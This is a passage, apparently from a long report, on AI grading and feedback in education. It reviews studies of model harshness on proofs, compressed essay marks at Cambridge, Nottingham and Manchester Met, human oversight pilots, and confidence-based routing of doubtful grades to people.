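The student's argument is correct, but it doesn't explain why an event with probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average, why the expected waits can be added, or why the sum in brackets grows like log *n*. If the lectures covered all three steps, a TA would probably award the top level, worth 8 points, which requires "an appropriate level of detail". A grader who had not attended the lectures could call the justification incomplete and choose the next level down, worth 6.5. Graders can't decide between the two levels from the rubric alone, because the appropriate level of detail depends on what this class already knows. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the model marked students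 down for skipping steps even where the course's conventions allowed it.

Mistakes that carry over from one part to the next cause a second problem. Suppose the lecturer had divided the question into three parts, asking for the probability, the wait and the total. A student miscounts and gives the probability as (*n* − *k* + 1)/*n*. The other two parts follow correctly from this wrong figure, and the total is still Θ(*n* log *n*). A human grader would normally deduct points once and then check the other parts using the student's figure. A grader who checks each part against the sample solution will find three wrong formulas and may deduct points three times.

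The Princeton model was given the earlier parts and told that answers didn't have to match the sample solution, but it still sometimes penalised students for taking a different approach. Mahinpei and colleagues think the linked parts explain the poor agreement on part E, although they studied a single question and could not rule out another cause specific to that part. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a similar fault in an automatic grader for competition proofs. A student could lose points at several checkpoints for one misconception and then lose more for a major error, so a solution that made real progress scored 0 out of 7.

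Model graders can also be too generous. On other competition proofs, *RefGrader* (2025) found that models gave weak attempts too much credit and rewarded incomplete outlines. The instructions also matter a great deal. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 28 discrete mathematics exams. Asking for generous partial credit brought every model's marks closer to the human marks, but the correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. With so few exams, the fall may be due to chance, but a prompt that corrects a marker's average severity does not necessarily rank the students more accurately.

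### What a strict reader is good for

Thirteen other TAs then ranked the comments without knowing who had written them. They could also rank the option of writing their own comment from scratch. Where both human graders had left comments, the model's comment came first in 28 of 81 rankings, ahead of the graduate TA's (25), the undergraduate TA's (15) and writing from scratch (13). The TAs liked the model's thorough explanations of what was wrong, and many saw its comments as a good starting point.

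The collector's proof shows why the same behaviour can be unwelcome in a grade and useful in a comment. If the model is grading, a student who never explained why 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* grows like log *n* loses 1.5 points. In a comment, the same objection takes a few seconds to read and may lead to a fuller proof next time, and a TA who finds it fussy can delete it. For the student who miscounted, a comment could suggest trying *k* = 0, which gives a probability greater than 1. That helps however many points the slip deserves, because a commenter mainly has to find and explain a fault rather than decide how much it matters.

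However, first places alone overstate how well the model did. Its comment also came last in 23 of those 81 rankings, and the graduate TA's comment had a slightly better average position (2.35 against 2.46). Where at most one human grader had commented, writing from scratch ranked better on average than the model's comment. The rankers were reacting to different kinds of work, valuing long comments on seriously flawed proofs but finding them tiresome on correct ones.

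The prompt may partly explain this result. It told the model to write a few sentences on how the student could improve, whatever the quality of the proof, whereas the TAs were free to write nothing. In 112 of the 325 rankings, neither human grader had commented. The prompt also told the model to base its comment on the grade it had just given, so an unduly harsh grade could make the comment too harsh as well. A better test would let the model leave no comment and would ask for comments without a grade.

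### Who drafts and who decides

Jisc, a non-profit body that supports technology in British colleges and universities, has been testing a division of this kind. Its year-long pilot, which involves 38 institutions according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*, required a person to oversee any marking or feedback by AI. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reported in May that this oversight had proved difficult and might save academics no time. Some academics risked being swayed by a polished AI evaluation, or glancing at it and clicking "next". Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) points out that a lecturer who carefully reviews both the work and the AI's comments may wonder what the AI was for, so cursory checking is not simply laziness.

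The most promising response was to change the order of the steps. In what Jisc calls dual marking, the lecturer first reads the student's work and makes notes on its overall effectiveness and most striking features. The AI then checks the work against each criterion and drafts feedback, which it revises after the lecturer responds. Lecturers should be less prone to anchoring because they form a view before seeing the AI's draft, but Jisc gives no figures for time saved or for the quality of the result.

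This arrangement also has the AI apply the criteria, the step at which the Princeton model was too harsh. That does little damage as long as the output is prose, because a lecturer with notes can correct it. It would do more damage if the software turned each criterion into points and added them up. Tom Moule, who leads Jisc's work on AI products, told Times Higher Education that the benefit may be richer and quicker feedback for the same effort. That is a more modest aim than the pilot's original one of cutting workload.

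Teachers in Washington State divided the work in a similar way. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot of the Colleague AI platform with 21 teachers, of whom 19 used its grading feature and 13 returned a survey. (The paper's conclusion mentions 20 teachers, but its methods section and usage logs both give 19.) The platform drafted rubrics, scores and comments. Teachers distrusted the scores, with good reason. The platform scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on the same ten-point assessment, and it deducted points for things not in the rubric. The comments worked better, and several teachers used them as a first draft.

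Teachers were more critical of the comments in the survey than in the interviews. Although 57% found them clear and actionable, 24% called them vague or unhelpful and 18% called them incorrect or misleading. In a group of 13, that last figure represents only two or three people. Teachers accepted the platform's comments more readily than its scores, but they still needed to read the comments before sending them out.

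Steven Swanson, an American engineering teacher, sent AI-written comments to students unread for a while. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026), he explains that two days of field trips had left him with about 450 ungraded assignments, so he built software that could draft a grade and a comment and return both to the student. Then a student told him how much an encouraging comment had meant and that it had prompted them to redo the assignment. Swanson had never seen the comment. In April 2026 he removed the option to return work without review.

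The comment was accurate and it worked, but Swanson objected that the student had received a teacher's judgement when no teacher had made one. He still has the software draft grades, but he again decides whether to release them, after checking each draft against the student's work and the rubric on a review screen. One person's account can't show how carefully he will be checking in the third month of term, but no draft can now reach a student unless he releases it.

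### How good the comments are

The best direct comparison of human and model comments comes from an introductory Python course. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) used 90 student answers to questions about what a short piece of code does. Nine TAs commented on 30 answers each, and OpenAI's o1 commented on all 90. Three of the researchers, who did not know which comments came from the model, scored the comments out of 10. A comment could earn two points each for acknowledging what was right, identifying a problem, guiding the student, not giving away the answer and using a natural tone.

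The model averaged 8.5. The nine TAs averaged 7.9, with a range from 6.0 to 9.6, and two of them did better than the model. The model was also more consistent, scoring at least 8 on 79% of its comments, compared with 62% for the TAs. People can also confuse grading with feedback. The lowest-scoring TA, who had long experience of marking code right or wrong, typically wrote "Incorrect answer" followed by the solution.

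These results support using a model for short comments on simple code, where the lecturer has already supplied correct answers. They don't show that it could replace a good teacher, because the TAs had no training in writing feedback and the rubric had no separate item for factual accuracy. In earlier work cited by *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), students who did not know who wrote the comments on their academic writing rejected more than 40% of the AI comments but fewer than 20% of their instructors'.

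Asking a model to check the comments is no substitute for asking people. When o1 scored the comments in Chen and colleagues' study, it rated its own higher than the human raters had, and the TAs' lower.

Good comments may also fail to produce lasting learning. Chen and colleagues summarise a trial in which 459 secondary students revised essays with or without comments from GPT-3.5. The comments improved the revisions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the students who received them did not write significantly better essays on the next topic. In another trial, 257 programming students did better while GPT-4 was explaining their errors, but lost almost all of the advantage when the explanations stopped. Both trials used older models, but students could also fail to learn from a newer model's better corrections if they simply copy them.

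### Mistakes that cost no marks

Jisc's *Formative First* (2026) recommends starting with formative feedback, which students can act on quickly, rather than with marks. Starting with marks looks worse on present evidence, since ai@cam's *AI in university assessment* reports that AI and examiners put essays in the same degree band only 35% to 63% of the time. But Jisc also warns that misleading feedback can harm learning, and a study at the University of Munich shows how this can happen.

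Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, examined 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote for 70 students on a mock statistics exam. Although the software gave GPT-4 the questions, the correct solutions and the scoring guidelines, the researchers found errors in 167 comments (7%), or more than two for each student. About 11% of comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of comments on right ones, so the feedback was about four times as likely to be faulty where students most needed an explanation.

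Some mistakes were annoying but easy to spot. GPT-4 told ten students that 0.3021 euros was wrong because the solution gave 30 cents. Herklotz and colleagues call others silent errors, plausible explanations that a beginner would have no reason to doubt. For example, one exam question used a variable that recorded only whether a household had any children, but GPT-4 told 30 students it was the number of children. GPT-4 also had trouble with linked questions. The exam supplied a fallback value for students who were stuck on an earlier part, but GPT-4 sometimes ignored it and treated their answers as wrong. In a later survey, 93% of the students who had used the software rated its comments useful, so student satisfaction evidently isn't a good test of accuracy.

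The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models probably make fewer such errors. But if teachers check less because errors are rarer, the remaining ones might not be easier to catch. The worst error may be telling a student that a wrong answer is right. Research cited in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that students have particular difficulty detecting this.

A wrong comment from a language model usually does less harm than a wrong mark in a final exam, but it is less likely to be noticed. Students who lose points have a reason to complain. Swanson's students complained when his software overlooked work at the edge of a cropped screenshot, and he gave the points back. A student who accepts a wrong explanation may discover the mistake only by repeating it in the exam.

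### Which comments need a person

One proposal is to divide feedback according to what it does. *A Tripartite Feedback Framework for AI-Assisted Assessment of Complex Reports* (2026) distinguishes comments on presentation, such as grammar and referencing, from checks of facts and procedures, and from evaluation of a student's reasoning. A single calculation might need all three, because it could be neatly laid out, arithmetically wrong and based on an unsuitable method. The paper leaves presentation to established software and evaluation to people. AI may help check facts only under five conditions:

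- It works solely from material that the assessor has chosen.
- A person reviews its output and has the final say.
- The task has a definite answer, or a set of acceptable answers listed in advance.
- Students know which comments came from AI.
- The system can withstand instructions that students hide in their files.

Nobody has tested this framework, and a university might find that meeting all five conditions takes longer than checking the facts by hand. The Munich results support the condition about review. GPT-4 had the lecturer's solutions and still made errors that went unnoticed because nobody read the comments before students did.

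The Princeton results fit the framework less neatly. Commenting on a proof means evaluating reasoning, which the framework reserves for people, yet TAs found the model's drafts most useful on seriously flawed proofs. They could use the drafts safely because they knew the subject well enough to reject bad ones, much as standard-anchored delegation would predict. The type of comment may therefore matter less than whether someone competent reads it first. Under the framework, evaluation would stay in human hands however good the technology became, but this position rests on a view of what teachers owe their students, which accuracy figures can't settle.

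Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI* describes a broader objection from a study led by Naomi Winstone, an educational psychologist at the University of Surrey. The objection is that tools which only produce comments turn feedback from a process into a product. In the Washington pilot, an average of only 8.7% of students submitted work more than once, although some assessments didn't allow it. Many of the platform's comments may have ended up as what Sadler called dangling data.

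Singapore's education ministry is introducing its tool, Markly, one subject at a time. Tushara (2026) reported in September, in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can now use it, and that some secondary schools are piloting it for English, history and social studies. The ministry is collecting feedback from schools before it decides how and when they will use the tool. This is sensible, because good comments on a geography answer are weak evidence that the tool will comment well on a history essay. Teachers must review everything the tool produces before students see it.

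Ghazali Abdul Wahab, who teaches English at Canberra Secondary School, first marks three to five scripts in detail so that Markly can imitate his marking style. His students were on the sixth draft of a social media post two weeks after finishing the first. He could not have marked the drafts that quickly by hand. Markly can give grades, but Ghazali has left grading off so that students concentrate on improving their drafts, and he grades the final version himself.

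## University essays and maths exams: how closely models match examiners

Universities that want to delegate grades as well as comments can consult a large test of models' grading. In May 2026, OpRaise, a research project led by the University of Cambridge and funded by its AI programme, ai@cam, published a report on how three models marked 761 psychology essays that examiners had already marked for real degrees. The essays came from 125 student volunteers at Cambridge, the University of Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results in October.

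### Three models at three universities

In March 2026, the team ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash without giving them any marked examples. The team could not use Google's larger models because of limits on access.

The researchers wrote 27 prompts, one for each combination of three choices. Each prompt included no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries or the full rubric. It also left out the usual distribution of marks, included it, or included it with a warning not to bunch marks in the middle. The model had to give a mark straight away, build one up criterion by criterion, or choose a degree class and then a mark within it. The researchers tried every prompt on a fifth of the essays, kept the best one for each model and measured accuracy on the other 608.

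Giving the models the full rubric did not make any of them more accurate, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. The warning about bunching didn't help either. Several teachers in Punjab would accept AI marking only if the model had the rubric. The rubric still gives teachers something to check the marks against, even though it didn't improve accuracy here.

British universities mark essays out of 100 and group the marks into classes: a First (70 or more), an upper second (60–69), a lower second (50–59), a Third (40–49) and a fail. The table compares the examiners' marks with a weighted average of the three models' marks.

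| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays in the test | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Kind of work | Invigilated exams | Exams and coursework | Coursework |
| Same degree class | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Within three marks | 51% | 41% | 25% |
| Average gap in marks | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| QWK | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, which announced the report, puts agreement on degree class at around half. This is roughly the average of the three universities' figures, but Manchester Met supplied most of the essays, and across all 608 the models matched the class only about 44% of the time.

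Even 35% agreement may overstate how well the models marked. About 36% of the Manchester Met essays had marks in the 60s, so a marker who gave every essay 65 without reading it would have matched the examiners' class about as often as the models did. At Cambridge, 53% of the essays were in the 60s, and the models matched the class ten percentage points more often than such a marker would have. The models' marks were somewhat informative at both universities, since they partly followed the examiners' ranking, but a department could easily mistake a narrow spread of marks for accurate marking.

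In May the researchers suspected that the models did worse at Manchester Met because its marks were more spread out. The October analysis mostly rules this out. The average error was 3.1 marks higher at Manchester Met than at Cambridge, and differences in the mix of grades explain only about 0.4 of those marks. Even among essays in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or the examiners' consistency. GPT-5.4 did best at Cambridge on most measures but had the lowest QWK of the three models at Manchester Met. A university therefore can't rely on another university's results, even in the same subject.

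### How well examiners agree with each other

Each essay in the study had one moderated mark, so the team could not measure how often two examiners would have agreed. The May report describes agreement between human markers of essays as often moderate, without giving a figure. Corsi and colleagues take their benchmark from older research. A 1997 study of a psychology degree found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units, and lower correlations on optional units. A 1990 study of blind marking in a university exam found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72.

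By this standard, the models' 0.68 at Cambridge is about what we would expect from a second examiner, while 0.48 at Nottingham is at the bottom of the range and 0.39 at Manchester Met is below it. The comparison is rough because the older studies used different essays and examiners. If Manchester Met's examiners disagreed with each other more than Cambridge's did, even an excellent model would have scored lower there.

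Essay markers can disagree widely. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Durham University in which five experienced markers graded the same scripts, each containing five short physics essays. The average correlation between two markers was 0.05, so they barely agreed about which scripts were better. The models' marks also had almost no correlation with the markers' average, but this is weak evidence about the models because that average was such a poor standard.

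### Marks squeezed towards the middle

On average, the models in the Cambridge-led study marked essays almost 12 marks too high when examiners had given them less than 50, and about 12 marks too low when examiners had given them a First. For essays in the low 60s, the models were less than two marks too low on average, although a typical mark was still about four too high or too low. The University of Cambridge warned in its announcement that AI is least accurate at the boundaries that matter most, between Firsts and upper seconds and between passes and fails. But the models' marks were close to the examiners' on average around 60, which is also an important boundary.

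Part of this pattern would appear with a second human marker. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.6, with the same spread and a class average of 63, an essay that one gives 75 will get about 70 from the other on average, because some essays get 75 partly through generous marking. A 10-mark difference between two essays would shrink to six marks. With the models it shrank to about 2.7, and their marks were less spread out than the examiners' at every university. The models therefore do compress marks, although the 12-mark errors somewhat overstate how much.

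A marker can compress marks this much and still look accurate on average. In an invented example, an examiner and two other markers grade eight essays.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 42 | 50 | 58 | 62 | 62 | 66 | 74 | 82 |
| Cautious marker | 57 | 59 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 63 | 65 | 67 |
| Erratic marker | 48 | 43 | 65 | 55 | 69 | 59 | 81 | 76 |

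The examiner, the cautious marker and the erratic marker all give an average mark of 62. Both markers differ from the examiner by 6.75 marks on average, and both match the examiner's degree class on four of the eight essays. But the erratic marker is never more than seven marks out, while the cautious marker is 15 marks out on the best and worst essays and awards no Firsts. QWK is 0.84 for the erratic marker and 0.47 for the cautious one. The cautious marker would score higher on rank correlation, because he or she puts the essays in the same order as the examiner.

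After researchers at Durham gave five models marked sample essays, the average gap between the models' combined marks and the human average fell from 13.4 to 3.2. Two human markers typically differed by 6.8. But the models ranked the scripts no better than before. They had apparently learned where marks usually fall, but not how to tell good essays from bad ones. An average of five people's marks also tends to lie near the middle, so a marker who avoids very high or low marks can easily come close to it.

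Multiplying each of the cautious marker's distances from 62 by four would recover the examiner's marks, but only because the order is perfect. With real models, stretching the marks also enlarges the models' mistakes. When Corsi and colleagues stretched the marks after correcting for general harshness, QWK rose by 0.04 but the average error grew by more than a mark.

### Training a model on a department's marks

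Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, tested whether students could use ChatGPT to estimate the mark an essay would get. They used 50 first-year bioscience essays from one British university and two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant. They trained ChatGPT inside a chat, without fine-tuning. In the simplest condition, ChatGPT had only the rubric and the essay. In another, it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. In the other two, it also received human marks, either alone or with the examiners' feedback.

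With only the rubric, GPT-4o's average was about one mark above the examiners' 66, a difference that could be due to chance. When it marked the essays in a single chat, its average rose to seven marks above theirs. Giving it the human marks reduced this excess, but its marking was still too generous, and the spread of marks was still narrower than with the rubric alone.

The errors on individual essays were much larger than the averages suggest. ChatGPT's overall marks ranged from 24 below the examiner's to 21 above. According to Kay and colleagues' statistical model, ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that an examiner gave 50, and about 67 to one that an examiner gave 80. It would therefore tell a student heading for a low mark that the essay was comfortably in the upper second class. However, only one academic had marked each essay. The researchers had also deliberately chosen essays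 from across the range, so the sample probably had more very good and very bad ones than a normal class.

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covered this study in August. The article mentions a 40-mark difference on an essay, but that was the largest difference on a single criterion, organisation, and no overall mark differed by that much. Its headline is true of the average student, but students who wrote the strongest essays would have lost marks.

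### Length and style

Cambridge's announcement also criticised the models for rewarding style over substance. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each essay, including its length, range of vocabulary and sentence structure. Together with the student's university, these features explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks but only 11.1% of the variation in the examiners' marks. Some of this difference is expected because averaging three models' marks removes noise, but the difference was nearly as large for each model separately.

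The October analysis weakens the charge that models reward length, because length and density of information were the strongest predictor of the examiners' marks as well as the models'. A rich vocabulary also went with higher marks from both. Sentence complexity was the only feature that predicted the models' marks but not the examiners', and the estimate for examiners is too imprecise to rule out a small effect. Long essays may earn higher marks by covering more material, so these correlations can't show that a model rewarded length itself.

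Other research seems to show the opposite. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that GPT and Llama models gave short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did. Both findings can be true if models use a narrower range of marks than examiners do. A model may give a long essay a higher mark than a short one, and still give the short one a higher mark than an examiner would.

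Vocabulary and sentence structure also vary with a student's language background and schooling. Corsi and colleagues suggest that a model that rewards these features could shift marks between groups of students for reasons unrelated to their understanding of psychology, but they did not test this.

### Exams with a right answer

Sapkota and Murshed found that models' totals were far from the human ones on 28 discrete mathematics exams, even though mathematics looks safer to delegate because a marker can check the answer. The exam had seven open-ended questions, and the researchers tested six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under two marking policies. The strict policy required explicit evidence and complete justification, while the generous one allowed credit for a valid idea despite imperfect notation or presentation.

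Average errors on the exam total ran from 12.5 to 18.4 points under the strict policy and from 8.0 to 13.8 under the generous one. The human totals spanned only about 30 points, so even the smallest average error could move a student a long way up or down the class. On single questions, the best models matched the human score exactly 22% of the time. Performance also varied greatly between questions. Under the generous policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.82 on the fifth question and 0.08 on the seventh.

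Models most often erred by marking too harshly, withholding credit for partly correct reasoning. Other failures were technical. Gemini sometimes could not find the file of exams, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave usable results only after the researchers split the file into three. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a usage limit and had to be restarted. A model that sees the exams in batches may also mark similar answers inconsistently across batches. Sapkota and Murshed had no second set of human marks, so they could not tell how much of the error came from the human graders.

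The Durham study included 1,151 school and textbook physics questions, most worth one or two marks. When the models had the solutions to these, the correlation between their marks and human marks was between 0.82 and 0.89. On 771 university exam questions, which usually carried more marks and came without solutions, it was between 0.61 and 0.69. Multi-step questions leave more room for judgement about partial credit. The marked answers came from older versions of GPT, and real students may make stranger mistakes.

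Yeadon and colleagues also looked at the short questions on which all five of their models disagreed completely with the human mark. Without a solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that deserved none, mostly plausible but wrong figures. With a solution, this fell to two, but the number of correct answers that all five marked zero rose from nine to 12. On one question, the models rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook answer was 9.4. An answer key helps models catch wrong answers, but it may also make them less likely to accept a right answer in another form.

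The answer key has to be right. When the researchers altered its solutions, the models' average error rose from 8% of the available marks to 32%. On five questions worth several marks, every model gave zero to a fully correct answer. An examiner who saw several good answers contradict the key would probably suspect a misprint. The models mostly followed the key, so one mistake in it could lower the marks of a whole cohort.

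### Results for later models

The best evidence on models newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is more favourable. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used 32,534 answers from mock GCSE exams, each marked independently by two examiners. For each subject, they calculated a model's average QWK with the two examiners and compared it to the examiners' QWK with each other.

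| Subject | Best model | Model and examiners | Two examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

These results cover handwritten maths and include a proper human benchmark, which the university studies of psychology, bioscience and discrete mathematics all lacked. But a model can agree with two examiners more than they agree with each other just by being more consistent than either, so the figures don't show that it marks better than an examiner. The English result comes from 899 answers to only eight questions. All three researchers work for Medly AI, and the answers came from the company's own mock exams.

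Fox and colleagues did not report errors at the top and bottom of the range, so it is unclear whether the newer models still give marks too close to the middle. These models may be better markers, or GCSE writing may be easier to mark than a university essay. Testing the newer models on the psychology essays would help settle this, but the students agreed to let only the original team use their work. Corsi and colleagues' October paper still relies on the marks from March.

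### What students and staff said

The Cambridge-led team also held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One at Manchester Met thought a student who had worked hard might feel that nobody important had received the essay. The government-school teachers in Punjab expected a similar reaction from their pupils. Participants accepted that human markers vary, and some welcomed it, but they were less tolerant of differences between AI and human marks. Staff suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs.

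Some participants suggested that people would trust a "specialised marking tool" more than "AI marking". They may be right, but a new name alone would give people no more reason to trust the marking.

### A large gap as a reason to look again

The OpRaise report also describes a way to use AI while keeping the examiner's mark. A model marks each essay independently, and a person reviews any large gap between its mark and the examiner's. Members of the project's advisory board thought that people should treat such disagreements as signals to interpret. This is much safer than letting a model decide the mark, but compression of the model's marks would make a simple version of the check unreliable.

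In the eight-essay example, suppose a gap of eight marks between the examiner and the cautious marker triggers a review. Essays 1, 2, 7 and 8 would be sent back, although the examiner had judged all four correctly. If the examiner then misread essay 8 and gave it 62 instead of 82, the cautious marker would still give it 67, and the five-mark gap would be too small to trigger a review. The check would therefore flag correct marks at the extremes but miss a serious error that moved a mark towards the middle. At Manchester Met, 26% of the essays were Firsts, and the models marked them almost 14 marks too low on average, so a ten-mark trigger would probably send most of them for review.

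A better trigger would compare the model's mark with the marks it usually gives essays that examiners have placed at the same level. The cautious marker normally gives 62 to an essay that the examiner marks at 62, so a 67 would stand out. Real models are less regular, and a department would need many of its own marked essays to learn what was normal. To test either trigger, it could have second examiners blind-mark the flagged essays and a random sample of the others. If the flagged marks changed no more often than the rest, the trigger would be no better than choosing essays for review at random.

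Adding more models would not provide independent second opinions. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the models' errors were unrelated. The models also agreed with each other most at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with examiners. They could share a bias or could all have noticed something the examiner missed, and we can't tell which from a single human mark. A reviewer should therefore read the essay before seeing either mark. Otherwise, the reviewer could anchor on the models' marks, which are usually too low for Firsts, and mark good essays down.

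## Sending only doubtful answers to a person

Comparing an examiner's mark with a model's can catch mistakes, but the examiner still has to read every script. Confidence routing reduces the reading by having software accept the model's high-confidence scores and send the other scripts to a person. New Zealand's national writing test uses a low-confidence flag for a similar purpose.

The procedure is short:

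1. People mark a batch of answers. The model scores the same answers and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each score.
2. Someone compares the two sets of marks and chooses a threshold, such as 0.9, above which the model's scores were right often enough.
3. The model scores new answers, and the software releases each score whose confidence reaches the threshold.
4. A person marks the other answers.

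Coverage is the share of answers that the software accepts, and the error rate is the share of accepted answers with a wrong score. If the software accepts 400 answers out of 1,000 and scores 20 of those wrongly, coverage is 40% and the error rate is 5%. A higher threshold normally lowers both. The teacher can see the coverage on a new exam but not the error rate, because nobody marks the accepted answers. She has to assume that the error rate has not changed since the first batch.

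### Calibration and ranking

A threshold of 0.9 is easy to interpret if the model's confidence is calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers sort the scores into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of scores that were right:

**ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|**

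Here nᵢ is the number of scores in group *i*, and n is the total. Suppose a model scores 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right (80%). It scores another 40 with a confidence of 0.7 and gets 28 right (70%). Its confidence is off by 0.1 in the first group and exact in the second, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Routing depends on the model giving higher confidence to right scores than to wrong ones, which a perfect ECE does not guarantee. If a model scores 75% of answers correctly and gives every score a confidence of 0.75, its ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate the right scores from the wrong ones. AUC (area under the curve) measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right score has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

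Temperature scaling is a common repair for poor calibration. A language model produces a raw number z for each possible mark, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by a constant, T:

**Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)**

Pᵢ is the probability of mark *i*, and the sum runs over every possible mark *j*. The model awards the mark with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the raw numbers for three possible marks are 2, 0 and 0, the confidence is 0.79 when T is 1, 0.58 when T is 2, and 0.96 when T is 0.5. The mark is the same in all three cases. Developers try many values of T on answers that people have marked and keep the one with the lowest ECE.

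When there are only two possible marks, temperature scaling leaves the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUC doesn't change. Scaling makes a confidence threshold easier to interpret but doesn't help find more errors.

### Asking the model how sure it is

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, March 2026) compares three ways to get a confidence score from a model. The first asks the model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 10. The second runs the same request five times and takes the share of runs that agree with the majority. The third uses the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no" in its verdict. The seven models tested had downloadable weights and between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

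Each task was a yes-or-no decision about whether an answer met a rubric item. The team used 8,392 long answers from a chemistry course, 10,804 short answers from SciEntsBank (a collection of school science questions), and 3,559 answers about electronics that averaged ten words.

Asking the model to rate its confidence worked best, with an average expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for repeated runs and 0.235 for word probabilities. Repeated runs did poorly because all five gave the same verdict 89.5% of the time, which counts as a confidence of 1.0. Even a three-to-two split counts as 0.6. The average confidence therefore works out at about 0.97, although the models were right only about 74% of the time, and that gap accounts for nearly all of the calibration error. Repeated runs also cost five times as much.

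OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the best-calibrated model. When it rated its own confidence, its ECE averaged 0.100 and its AUC 0.668. So if a teacher picked one right mark and one wrong mark at random, the wrong one would have the higher confidence rating about a third of the time.

This model was right on about 76% of answers, so about 24 marks in 100 would be wrong. If the confidence scores for right and wrong marks follow separate bell curves of the same width, a teacher who checked the 30 answers with the lowest confidence would find about 11 of the 24 wrong marks, compared with about seven if she chose 30 answers at random. With the confidence scores, she would still miss the other 13, which would go out uncorrected among the 70 answers she didn't check.

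The confidence figures also cluster near the top of the scale. Among the ratings and word probabilities, 86% were above 0.8 and fewer than 1% were below 0.2. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues call this a "confidence floor". A teacher who set the threshold at 0.5 because it is the midpoint would send almost no answers to a person, so she needs to check the range of figures the model actually gives before choosing a threshold.

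Recalibrating the figures may remove the advantage of asking the model for a rating. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, adjusted each method on human-marked answers from SciEntsBank before comparing them. Repeated runs then had an ECE of 0.029, against 0.051 for the model's own rating. The main fault of repeated runs in the March comparison was that their figures were too high overall, which recalibration can fix.

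Cong and colleagues got better results by also using information about the students' answers. Their software grouped similar answers and measured how consistently people had marked each group. The model's score was less dependable where people had given similar answers different marks. When the software held back the least certain 40% of answers, accuracy rose from about 70% to 90% on the rest. In the March comparison, only about 20% of GPT-OSS-120B's scores on SciEntsBank answers could be accepted at the same accuracy. But the two teams used different parts of the collection, and the grouping method needed about 450 human-marked answers from the same source.

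No method of identifying doubtful grades is likely to be best everywhere. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty measures based on five repeated gradings with 14 models, including GPT-5. A simple measure of the spread of the five marks did best on average, but the ranking of the measures varied more between questions than between models.

### What 1,000 answers would cost

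In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' results, GPT-OSS-120B marked 79.1% of SciEntsBank answers correctly. Its marks could be accepted on 11.5% of the answers with an error rate of 5%, or on about 20% with an error rate of 10%. As a worked example, suppose there are 1,000 answers, and a person takes one minute to mark each and makes no mistakes.

| Policy | Accepted automatically | Marked by a person | Human time | Wrong marks released |
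|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person marks everything | 0 | 1,000 | 16 h 40 min | 0 |
| Strict threshold | 115 | 885 | 14 h 45 min | 6 |
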